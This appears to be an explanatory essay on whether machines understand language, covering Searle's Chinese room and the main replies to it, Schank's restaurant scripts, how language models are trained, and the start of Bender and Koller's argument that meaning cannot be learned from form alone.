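# From the Chinese room to stochastic parrots: the argument that machines do not understand language

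## Two arguments forty years apart, and the terms they use

The Chinese room and "stochastic parrots" are two well-known arguments that a computer can handle language fluently without understanding it. The American philosopher John Searle published the first in 1980. The linguist Emily Bender and several co-authors set out the second in papers from 2020 and 2021, when language models (programs that learn to predict text) were already writing passable English.

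The two claims differ more than their reputations suggest. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) claims that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, however good the program's answers are. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rulebook. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, claim that a system that learns only from text has no way to learn what the text means (Bender and Koller, 2020). They illustrate this with an octopus that listens in on an underwater telegraph cable. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the nickname "stochastic parrot" to a system that joins bits of language by probability, without reference to meaning.

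Most people who come across these arguments now are using a chatbot and want to know whether to believe what it tells them. Bender has described the problem as one of being fooled. She told Tech Brew in 2021 that English speakers automatically read meaning into well-formed English, and so come to think that the computer has said something when it has only reproduced patterns. Readers who take either argument as a reason for distrust are assuming some link between understanding and reliability, meaning how often a system's output is correct for a stated kind of task under stated conditions.

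### Form, meaning and three senses of "understanding"

One of Bender and Koller's examples is the sentence "Open the window!" Its form is whatever an observer could record, such as the thirteen letters, two spaces and exclamation mark, the sounds of somebody saying it, or the bytes in a file. Using form alone, without any information about windows, a program can count the letters, swap "window" for "door", or look up which word most often follows "open the".

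Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to bring about. Somebody who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a listener to open a particular window. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) such that a speaker can use e to evoke i. They distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses of a sentence. The conventional meaning of "Open the window!" does not specify which window the speaker means, or whether the speaker is hot or has smelled gas. A listener infers these from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

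Searle calls the two sides syntax and semantics. Syntax covers operations that identify symbols purely by their shapes, and semantics covers what the symbols mean. Both camps also talk about grounding, which is a connection between symbols and things outside language. A toddler who hears "window" while a parent points at one is getting grounding for the word. Grounding can come from perception, action or interaction with other speakers. The things outside language need not be physical. Bender and Koller include bank accounts, computer file systems and purely imaginary worlds among the things that speakers have intents about.

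"Understanding" is the word that causes the trouble, because people in this debate use it in three senses.

For Searle, to understand is to be in a mental state that is about something. Philosophers' technical term for this aboutness is "intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the examples of a desire for chocolate and a thought about Manhattan or Harry Potter. Searle allows that understanding comes in degrees. He reports that he understands stories in English, understands them less well in French and even less well in German, and doesn't understand them at all in Chinese. He says his car and his adding machine understand nothing. He considers it a metaphor to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and thinks the metaphor comes naturally because tools are extensions of their users' purposes.

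Bender and Koller use "understand" in a narrower sense, more like a task. Understanding an expression (e) means recovering the speaker's intent (i) from it. A listener who hears "Open the window!" and works out what the speaker wants has understood it, whether or not they open the window. The definition does not mention consciousness.

The third sense is functional, and engineers often mean something like it. In this sense, a system understands restaurants if it uses information about them correctly across many tasks, such as answering questions about a meal, summarising a story about one, or noticing that a customer left without paying. A person can consistently say that a program has functional understanding but not Searle's kind, so the claim that a machine "understands" is hard to assess until somebody says which sense is meant.

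### Programs with scripts

Searle argued against a position he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, including understanding, and that the program thereby explains how people understand. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. His example of strong AI was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, which he chose because he knew it best, but he said the same argument would apply to any other program.

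Schank's group was working on the problem that stories leave most things out. Searle gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Everyone who is asked whether he ate it answers no, even though the story doesn't include this. Readers fill the gap with what they already know about restaurants, so a program needs that knowledge too if it is to answer such questions.

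The Yale solution was to write it in by hand. A script, as defined in 1975 by Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, is a fixed chain of events, each making the next possible, that gives the normal course of a familiar situation. There could be a script for a birthday party or a football game. Schank's sketch of the restaurant script, from the customer's point of view, has four scenes:

| Scene | What the customer does |
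|---|---|
| Entering | Goes in, looks for a table, walks to it, sits down |
| Ordering | Gets a menu, reads it, decides, tells the waitress |
| Eating | Gets the food, eats it |
| Exiting | Asks for the check, tips the waitress, goes to the cashier, pays, leaves |

The program's notation represents each step as one of a small set of basic acts. ATRANS, for example, stands for a transfer of possession, such as receiving a menu or leaving a tip. Words such as "restaurant" or "diner" activate the script, but only in the right context. Schank did not want the sentence "Fuel oil was delivered to the restaurant" to activate it.

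The program that used these scripts was SAM, for Script Applier Mechanism. In *What Makes SAM Run?*, Lehnert describes a session in which the input was a short story. A hostess seats John and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip and goes. Although the story doesn't mention him eating, SAM printed "Lobster" when asked what John ate and "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed it.

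Lehnert explains how SAM produced some of its answers. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, it printed "No, the hostess gave John a menu", which is more helpful than a plain no. The script contained a fixed event in which the customer gets a menu, but the person who hands it over could vary. The program matched the fixed part of the question to the script, then looked up who handed over the menu in this story. For many "why" questions, SAM had a list of goals, with eating at the top and steps such as ordering, paying and leaving underneath, and it answered, roughly, with the next goal. For example, it answered that the hostess gave John a menu so that he could order, and that John paid the bill so that he could leave.

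All of this works only for what the script covers. Lehnert's examples of harder questions include why John walked to the restaurant, which requires information that no restaurant script contains. She also gives a story in which a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor and John eats it anyway. A person guesses that John did not see it fall. Lehnert considered the general problem of noticing and explaining such oddities far from solved.

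Schank's group knew about the limit. Schank and his co-author Robert Abelson wrote in *Plans* that SAM would be able to understand any story for which it had the knowledge, but that nobody could put in every possible script. The abstract of their 1975 paper, *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, also describes SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand". Searle set out to refute the literal reading of such statements about understanding.

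### Language models

Bender and her co-authors criticise language models, which contain no hand-written scripts. They define a language model as a system trained to predict a token from its context. A token is a small unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single character. Some models use only the text before the missing token, while others, such as Google's BERT of 2019, use the text on both sides.

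To train a language model on the sentence "The man stormed out of the restaurant without leaving a tip," the training software hides the last word and feeds in the rest. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "tip" gets 0.05 early in training, with the remainder spread over "message", "trace", "coat" and thousands of others. The software computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the real word, which here is about 3.0. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that "tip" would get a slightly higher probability next time. Once that probability reaches 0.7, the penalty is about 0.36. Training repeats this process on an enormous quantity of text.

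To produce text, the software picks one of the likely next tokens, adds it to the end, and has the model predict again. If "tip" ranks highest, that is because the developers trained the model on many texts that people wrote about restaurants, not because anyone programmed in the fact that angry customers withhold tips.

Claude Shannon proposed the idea of a language model in the 1940s, and engineers were building language models into speech recognisers by the 1980s. The change around 2020 was in the models' size. Bender and colleagues list BERT with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from a year later, with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes.

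GPT-3 was a text-only model, trained on plain text without labels, pictures or anything else attached. Bender and Koller's argument covers only such models. They say explicitly that it does not apply when the training data contain something beyond form, such as photographs paired with sentences, or pairs of texts in which people have marked one as following from the other.

### What developers added after 2020

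Chatbot developers in 2026 still begin with text prediction, but on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Developers have also added several things that GPT-3 did not have.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Bender (2026) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers or ordinary users rate what a model produces, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model further. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, so developers can score far more answers than people could read. Anthropic lists this kind of preference data among its training material, and OpenAI used material from users and human trainers for GPT-5.6.

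Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was also trained on more than a billion images, including images from web pages that combine text and pictures and from collections of captioned pictures. A caption links words to something other than words, which plain text prediction never does.

Developers also train models on tasks with answers that a program can check, so the score doesn't depend on human opinion. If the problem is 17 × 24, for example, the program returns 1 if the model's final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program can run the code against tests. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored 1 more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to the later training of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such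 models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

Some chatbots can also use tools to search the web, run a calculation or operate other software. The model writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the text from which the model continues. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes early systems, including Toolformer, whose developers taught models to make such calls largely from worked examples. Later developers added rewards that a program computes, for example by checking whether the model made the right calls in the right order. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) notes that one aim of giving models web search engines or interpreters for the programming language Python is to improve factual accuracy.

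People disagree about whether any of these additions gives a model more than form. Bender maintains that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still manipulate only form.

### The ELIZA effect, reliance and trust

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist using a handful of rules. It turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" and could answer the word "everybody" with "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to recognise that the replies were mechanical. But as Bender retells it, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because it produces human-sounding language is now called the ELIZA effect.

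Relying on a machine's output means acting on it because it is probably right, as people do with a bathroom scale. Trust in the fuller sense also involves holding someone answerable if the output is wrong.

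## Searle's Chinese room and its critics

Searle, who taught at Berkeley and died in 2025, tested theories of the mind by imagining that his own mind worked as a theory described and asking what that would be like. In 1980 he tried this on Schank's story programs. The resulting thought experiment became so famous that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by 1991 defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting it.

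### Inside the room

Searle imagines being locked in a room and given three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. The second batch comes with English rules for matching its symbols with those in the first. The third comes with more English rules, which connect its symbols to the earlier ones and tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He can follow all these rules by comparing shapes. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, a retelling for *Scientific American*, Searle (1990) gives a sample rule: take a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another.

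Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call what he hands back "answers" and the English rules the "program". He is doing by hand roughly what SAM did with its restaurant stories.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He knows that the English stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, but he has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

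Searle therefore grants that the machine performs perfectly, so pointing out how well a computer answers questions doesn't contradict him. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, he wrote that he expected remarkable progress in simulating human behaviour, but that it would make no difference to his argument, which depends only on the definition of a digital computer.

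The idea of people acting as a computer was older than Searle's thought experiment. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess that a person could carry out without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In Searle's version he imagines doing all the work himself, so he can say from his own experience whether he understood anything.

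### The narrow argument

One can set out the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, as a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes an opponent's claim and derives something false from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
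3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle doesn't need to know what the program is, so he lets his opponents pick any program, including one that nobody has written yet. He needs only one counterexample, because strong AI as he defines it is a claim about every system with the right program, even a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills. Searle insists that its supporters are saying such a computer must be thinking, not just that it might be, because they hold that running the program is all there is to thinking.

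The thought experiment is meant to show that Searle could run the program and understand nothing. Most philosophers share his verdict on the room. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports that 67% said the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18% said it does. A few critics say that even the man himself might understand. Larry Hauser, for example, accuses Searle of moving too quickly from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", since people can be wrong about their own minds. That is possible, but the man couldn't say in English what any of the symbols mean, which is normally good evidence that someone doesn't know a language.

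Searle's argument depends heavily on what is supposed to do the understanding. His reductio assumes that if strong AI is true, the system that runs the program understands, and he counts himself as that system. Schank's own group was inconsistent about this. A 1978 paper by Schank credits the computer with understanding in its title but credits the program, SAM, in its body. Most of the classic replies start from the point that if the thing that understands is neither the man in the room nor anything he can introspect on, his ignorance of Chinese proves little.

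### The wider argument

Searle also wanted to explain why the man fails to understand. In 1984, and again in 1990, he gave an argument that one can state without mentioning a room at all:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs alone do not amount to minds and are not enough to produce them.

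Searle calls programs "formal" because one can specify their every step in abstract symbols. A rule might make the machine print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The 0s and 1s don't have to stand for numbers or anything else, which is why the same hardware can run a payroll and then a chess game. He says minds are different because thoughts and wishes are about something.

Few people in AI would have disputed either of those points in 1984. The argument depends on the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, which Searle defended in more than one way. *Can Computers Think?* calls it a "conceptual truth" and presents the Chinese room as a reminder of something people already knew. In 1990 Searle said the claim was true by definition "at one level", but also that the Chinese room had "demonstrated" it. These are different kinds of support, because the claim depends on the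 thought experiment being sound only if it is not already true by definition.

Searle argued that running a program doesn't, by itself, guarantee any mental contents. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, he repeated this and said again that he had not shown that a computer can't be conscious. Popular summaries often say he proved that computers can't think, but he denied this. He thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines that think. He also thought an artificial molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being would presumably think, and he regarded the question of whether only biological systems can think as "up for grabs". His argument doesn't count against weak AI either, since a computer model of the mind can be as useful as a computer model of the weather without being a mind.

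### What brains have and programs lack

If programs aren't enough, something else must explain why people understand English. Searle argues that brains cause minds through specific biological processes. He gives the example of thirst, at least some kinds of which occur when the peptide angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the brain's hypothalamus. He concludes that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's.

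He considered this conclusion trivial. If a diesel engine drives a car as fast as a petrol engine does, it must produce at least as much power, but this doesn't tell us how the diesel engine works. Similarly, if Martians turned out to have mental lives but only green slime in their heads, the slime must have the relevant powers, and chemists could investigate why.

Searle argued that a computer simulation copies the formal pattern of a process but not its causal powers. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and a computer model of the stomach can't digest a pizza. He saw no reason to think that a simulation of understanding would actually understand.

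The comparison is persuasive if understanding is like digestion, but less so if it is like playing chess. Someone who follows Turing's written instructions and sends the moves to an opponent seems to have taken part in a real game, whoever or whatever deserves credit for the moves. Searle needs understanding to be like digestion, and believers in strong AI think it is like chess, so the examples can't settle the disagreement.

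Searle also never specifies which of the brain's powers are relevant. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), printed in *Scientific American* as a reply to his article, the San Diego philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that a machine wouldn't need all of them, such as the power to smell bad when rotting, just as an aircraft doesn't need to lay eggs. They assumed that Searle meant only the powers relevant to intelligence, but they thought that only research could show which those are. They cited Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, who had built an artificial retina and cochlea out of chips. These contained no neurochemicals, but they responded to real light and sound with output much like that of the natural organs. The Churchlands didn't claim that the retina could see, because it had no brain to send its output to.

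The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that the causal power Searle has in mind is the pattern of connections between neurons, which carries out the right information processing. If he is right, a computer could have it too. Searle's conclusion doesn't rule that out, and an engineer couldn't use it to decide what to build.

### "The whole system understands"

Searle presented the room to several audiences before he published it, and he labelled the replies with the places where he had heard them, such as Berkeley, Yale and MIT. The most common was the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say the whole system does. In their view, he is only one part of it, like the central processor in a computer, and the other parts include the rulebook, the scratch paper and the baskets of symbols.

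Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that isn't in him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either, because it would be just a part of him.

He adds that the systems reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. If an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, then stomachs would understand, since one can describe a stomach as processing information. Searle anticipates the objection that a stomach takes in food and can't answer questions about a story. He replies that, to the man in the room, there is no more information in the Chinese symbols than in a meal, and that only people outside treat them as information. Some AI researchers were willing to attribute mental states widely. John McCarthy, who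 coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that even thermostats have beliefs. Searle recalls in *Can Computers Think?* that he once asked McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that the temperature was fine. Searle holds that any theory implying that thermostats have beliefs is false.

In the memorising argument, Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't understand and the system is part of him. That doesn't follow, because a part of a person can do things that the whole person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Some module in the catcher's brain solves tensor equations to predict where the ball will go, even if the catcher couldn't solve one himself. The philosophers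 David Cole and Ned Block say that a man who memorised the whole program would be less like a single confused person than like a case of multiple personality, with one person in his head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese.

Searle had considered something like this in 1980. He wrote that the English part of the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". That describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols when he reflects on them. But the dispute is over whether the Chinese part knows any more than he does, and Searle's description assumes that it doesn't.

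Searle's question about why anyone should believe that the system understands is stronger. The only evidence is that it gives the right answers, and he built the example to question whether right answers are enough to show understanding. So the memorising argument doesn't refute the systems reply, but the systems reply gives people who doubt strong AI no reason to change their minds.

### Whose favourite colour?

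A variant called the virtual mind reply is a stronger objection. When Searle's article first appeared, Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested that a running program might create a new agent, distinct from the operator, the hardware and the system as a whole. As a rough analogy, a games console can run one character who is clever and speaks Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English, but nobody would say the console itself is both clever and stupid.

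Cole, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the argument, developed the reply by considering what the room would be asked. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants, but a room that could pass for a native speaker would also have to deal with questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" In Searle's own 1990 version, the people outside ask about a favourite colour, and the symbols he hands back mean that it is blue, though green is nice too. He might hate blue, since his tastes, memories and opinions have no influence on the answer. It comes entirely from the rulebook and the baskets of symbols, so if it expresses anyone's preference, the preference is not Searle's.

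In another of Cole's examples, one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers express different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds behind these answers, there are two, and neither can be the operator.

Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) made the same point more abstractly, saying that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities" (quoted in the Stanford entry). David Chalmers compared the operator to a demon who merely keeps the causal process going, and suggested that the room might contain two mental systems in the same physical space.

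The narrow argument fails against this version of strong AI, whose supporters now claim only that running the right program creates an understanding of Chinese in somebody. Searle's report that he doesn't understand Chinese is consistent with that claim. To refute it, he would have to show that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but he can report only on his own understanding. The original reductio remains valid, but its first premise describes a view that supporters of strong AI no longer need to hold.

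Searle's allies have replied that the extra mind is hard to believe in. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagines the whole population of India carrying out the program. He finds it very implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding with no effect on anyone's own consciousness. Many people will agree with him, but an appeal to implausibility is not the "simple and decisive refutation" Searle had promised.

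Cole shows only that if the room contains any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than the man. This doesn't establish that there is a second mind. The narrator of a novel can have a favourite colour that the novelist dislikes, and readers don't conclude that an extra person exists.

### Giving the computer a body

People who give the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, whereas most people know because they have seen, made or eaten one. The reply's supporters therefore propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones, arms and wheels, and letting it learn as a child does. Versions of this reply have attracted many philosophers and scientists, including Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett, Margaret Boden and Stevan Harnad, who argues that symbols need grounding in sensory and motor abilities.

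Searle first points out that this reply concedes that understanding isn't just a matter of running a program, since it also requires a connection with the world. He then imagines the room inside the robot's skull. He is still shuffling symbols, but without his knowing it, some of them now come from a television camera and some of those he hands out drive the robot's limbs. *Can Computers Think?* adds that when the robot picks up a hamburger, this causes the symbol for a hamburger to arrive in the room. The man doesn't know what caused it to arrive, so he can't tell what it means. Searle concludes that causal links with the world make no difference unless some mind represents them.

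Fodor accepted in 1980 that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs, but he thought a computer could have them if it also had the right causal connections to the world. In his view, Searle's example of a robot with a little man in its head ruled out only connections that pass through the man. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind of connection was.

This exchange rests on a disagreement about meaning. By around 1980 many philosophers had come to think that words get their reference from causal connections with things. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that feeds it a virtual world. He argued that the brain couldn't wonder whether it was in a vat, because its word "vat" had no connection with vats. If meaning works this way, a thinker's word can refer to something even if the thinker doesn't know about the connection.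 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a photograph of Turing, which is a photograph of him even if the viewer takes him for somebody else.

Searle rejected this approach and still thought meaning was subjective and bound up with consciousness. He therefore assumes that the hamburger symbol can have meaning inside the skull only if the man there can find out what it means. Someone with Putnam's view of meaning has no reason to assume that, so Searle's answer to the robot reply convinces only people who already share his view. He is right that the reply abandons strong AI as he defined it, but that definition matters much less to someone who wants to know whether a future computer could understand language than it did to Searle.

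The philosopher Tim Crane suggests that if Searle not only memorised the rules but also began to act among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols mean. That seems likely, but Searle would do it using his eyes and his ordinary intelligence, which he had before he saw the program.

### Water pipes, magnets and a gymnasium

Schank's programs worked nothing like a brain, so some critics proposed a program that would simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. They argued that if the speaker's brain understands the story, the program must understand it too.

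Searle found it odd that supporters of AI would appeal to a simulation of the brain, since the attraction of their project was that one could explain the mind without studying the brain. In his response, the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The rulebook tells him which valves to open, and once he has opened the right ones, the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the formal pattern of the neurons' activity.

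Searle could report that he didn't understand Chinese in the original room, but with the pipes he relies on a feeling that plumbing isn't the kind of thing that could understand. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (d. 1716) appealed to a similar feeling when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would find only parts pushing one another. But a visitor walking between the neurons of an enlarged brain would also see squirts of neurotransmitter and nothing that looks like understanding English.

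In 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn applied Searle's argument to a human brain. Suppose surgeons replace your brain cells with chips, a few at a time, and each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. You would go on talking just as you do now, but if Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn thought this absurd, and it is hard to say when the meaning would disappear or how anyone, including you, would notice.

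The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought his reasoning was bad, and they built a parallel argument to show why. Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone neither amount to luminance nor suffice to produce it. It concludes that electricity and magnetism are not enough to produce light. A sceptic in the 1860s could have supported this argument by asking James Clerk Maxwell, who had just proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, to imagine a man waving a magnet in a dark room. Maxwell's theory implies that the magnet produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black.

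Maxwell was still right that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The room is dark because the man waves the magnet roughly a million billion times too slowly to produce visible light. The dark room shows only that people couldn't see how waves might amount to light. The Churchlands thought the Chinese room likewise shows only that people can't yet see how symbol manipulation might amount to understanding.

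Searle answered that the analogy fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects and formal symbols don't. As a symbol, a 1 can only lead to the next step in the program. A computer's hardware does have physical effects, including heat and a humming noise, and Searle saw no logical reason why it couldn't also give off consciousness. But he said supporters of strong AI can't appeal to the physics of the hardware, because they hold that hardware is irrelevant.

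The two sides also disagreed about neural networks. The Churchlands expected little from the rule-following programs of the time, which had proved slow and clumsy at things animals do easily, such as recognising objects. They preferred networks in which layers of simple units pass signals along connections whose weights are adjusted by training on examples. Today's language models belong to this broad family. The Churchlands argued that the Chinese room has no bearing on such networks because they don't follow rules for manipulating symbols.

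Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of men who speak only English. Each man does the job of one unit in the network, and together they produce correct Chinese answers, though none of them knows any Chinese. The Churchlands replied that no single neuron in their brains understood English either. They also calculated that matching a brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and about 10³ connections for each, would take around 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If such a system were built, they said, the sensible default would be to assume that it could think.

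Searle is right about one part of this exchange. A serial machine can compute anything that a parallel network can, so in principle one man with a pencil could do all the network's arithmetic. If the Chinese room argument works against SAM, it also works against neural networks. But the objection about parts and wholes applies even more clearly to the gymnasium than to the room.

### How anyone could tell

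According to the "other minds" reply, people can judge whether others understand only by their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as a person, consistency seems to require crediting it with understanding too. Searle answered briefly that the problem is not how he knows that other people have mental states, but what he is attributing to them when he says that they do. He took the room to show that mental states can't be just computation and the right output, because those can occur without understanding.

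Searle's distinction between what understanding is and how people detect it is fair, but it has an awkward consequence. If a system can behave perfectly and understand nothing, no conversation could reveal that it doesn't understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that natural selection couldn't have selected against a lack of understanding, since a creature without understanding would have survived and reproduced just as well as one with it.

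Searle says people attribute minds to dogs and monkeys partly because they can't otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour, and partly because the animals have eyes, noses and skin like their own. He agrees that it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a human being, as long as one knew nothing more about it. But he would withdraw the attribution on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. For him, knowledge of the mechanism outweighs any amount of behavioural evidence. That policy makes sense only if a program can't produce understanding, which is what the wider argument is about.

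Several critics think the room misleads people because it is so slow. Dennett, who called the thought experiment an "intuition pump", argued that speed is essential to intelligence because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it will not survive. Maudlin disagreed, arguing that the existence of aliens who thought a thousand times faster than humans would not show that humans fail to understand their own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, though the room's slowness may still explain why it seems so obviously mindless.

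### Is the main premise argued for or assumed?

The Churchlands thought that Searle's claim that syntax isn't enough for semantics provided "90 percent" of the support for his conclusion, since the claim and the conclusion are nearly identical. Researchers in classical AI were betting that symbol manipulation, organised in the right way and connected to the right inputs and outputs, would produce understanding. By taking his claim as an axiom, Searle assumed that they were wrong.

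Searle admitted spending little time arguing for the axiom, because he regarded it as a logical truth, but he offered to show that denying it leads to nonsense. He supposed that there really is Chinese thinking going on in the room. The man gets bored and treats the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window finds she can read them as stock-market predictions. Searle concluded that the system has no meaning of its own, because there is no limit to the interpretations people could give the same symbols.

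Reinterpreting a whole conversation is harder than Searle suggests. An interpretation of the symbols as chess would have to keep making sense whatever the people outside asked next. Searle later claimed that, under some interpretation, the molecules in a wall are running the word processor Wordstar. Chalmers and Block made the related point that a computer running a program must also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it never receives, and a wall has no such dispositions. Even if several interpretations did fit, causal connections with the world might still settle which was correct, as defenders of the robot reply would say. At most, Searle's example shows that symbols alone don't determine their meaning.

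Whether Searle's argument works depends on what he means by a program. Chalmers parodies it by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to treat a written recipe as if it were the activity of baking. Dennett likewise points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add.

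Searle could answer that the crumbliness comes from the flour, and that nobody gets a cake by following the recipe with sand. Strong AI, by contrast, is supposed to work with any ingredients. His critics reply that a running program does give its hardware one physical property that matters, namely a causal organisation in which each state leads to the next in a particular way. Beer cans and silicon chips would share that organisation if they ran the same program. If understanding depends on causal organisation, both would have it. If it depends on something like the chemistry of neurons, neither would. (Dennett, who took the side of organisation, thought it unlikely in practice that the right programs could run on anything but a brain.)

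Searle's claim that syntax isn't enough for semantics is true of programs as abstract objects, but hardly anyone in AI needed to deny that. The dispute is over whether it is true of running computers, and Searle mostly assumes that it is. The support he offers is the Chinese room, which shows that the man doesn't understand Chinese but leaves open whether anything else there does.

In 2002 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and Stuart Eisenstadt distinguished two versions of strong AI. "Logical" strong AI is the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test, by passing for a person in a typed conversation, necessarily understands. "Empirical" strong AI is the thesis that somebody could program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. Simon and Eisenstadt accepted that Searle's narrow argument had refuted the logical thesis but denied that it had any bearing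 on the empirical one. Even the first verdict is a little generous given the virtual mind reply, since Searle has shown only that whoever or whatever runs the program need not understand. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that passing the Turing test is not enough for conscious intelligence, because it also matters how a machine gets from the question to the answer.

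## Bender and Koller: meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Searle granted his opponents that somebody had already written the perfect rulebook. Bender and Koller asked whether a learner could work out such a rulebook from text. They built on an older puzzle about a dictionary.

### The dictionary problem

Suppose you want to learn Chinese, and all you have is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. You look up a word and find a string of characters you can't read. You look those up and find more. After years of this, you might be very good at predicting which characters appear in which entry, but you still wouldn't know that one of them stands for a horse.

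Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used this example to ask how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He answered that some words must get their meaning from something other than words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which follows Harnad, traces that meaning to people's ability to use their senses and bodies to pick out the things words refer to. A reader who already knows enough of the defining words can learn the rest from the dictionary, which raises the question of how small that starting vocabulary could be.

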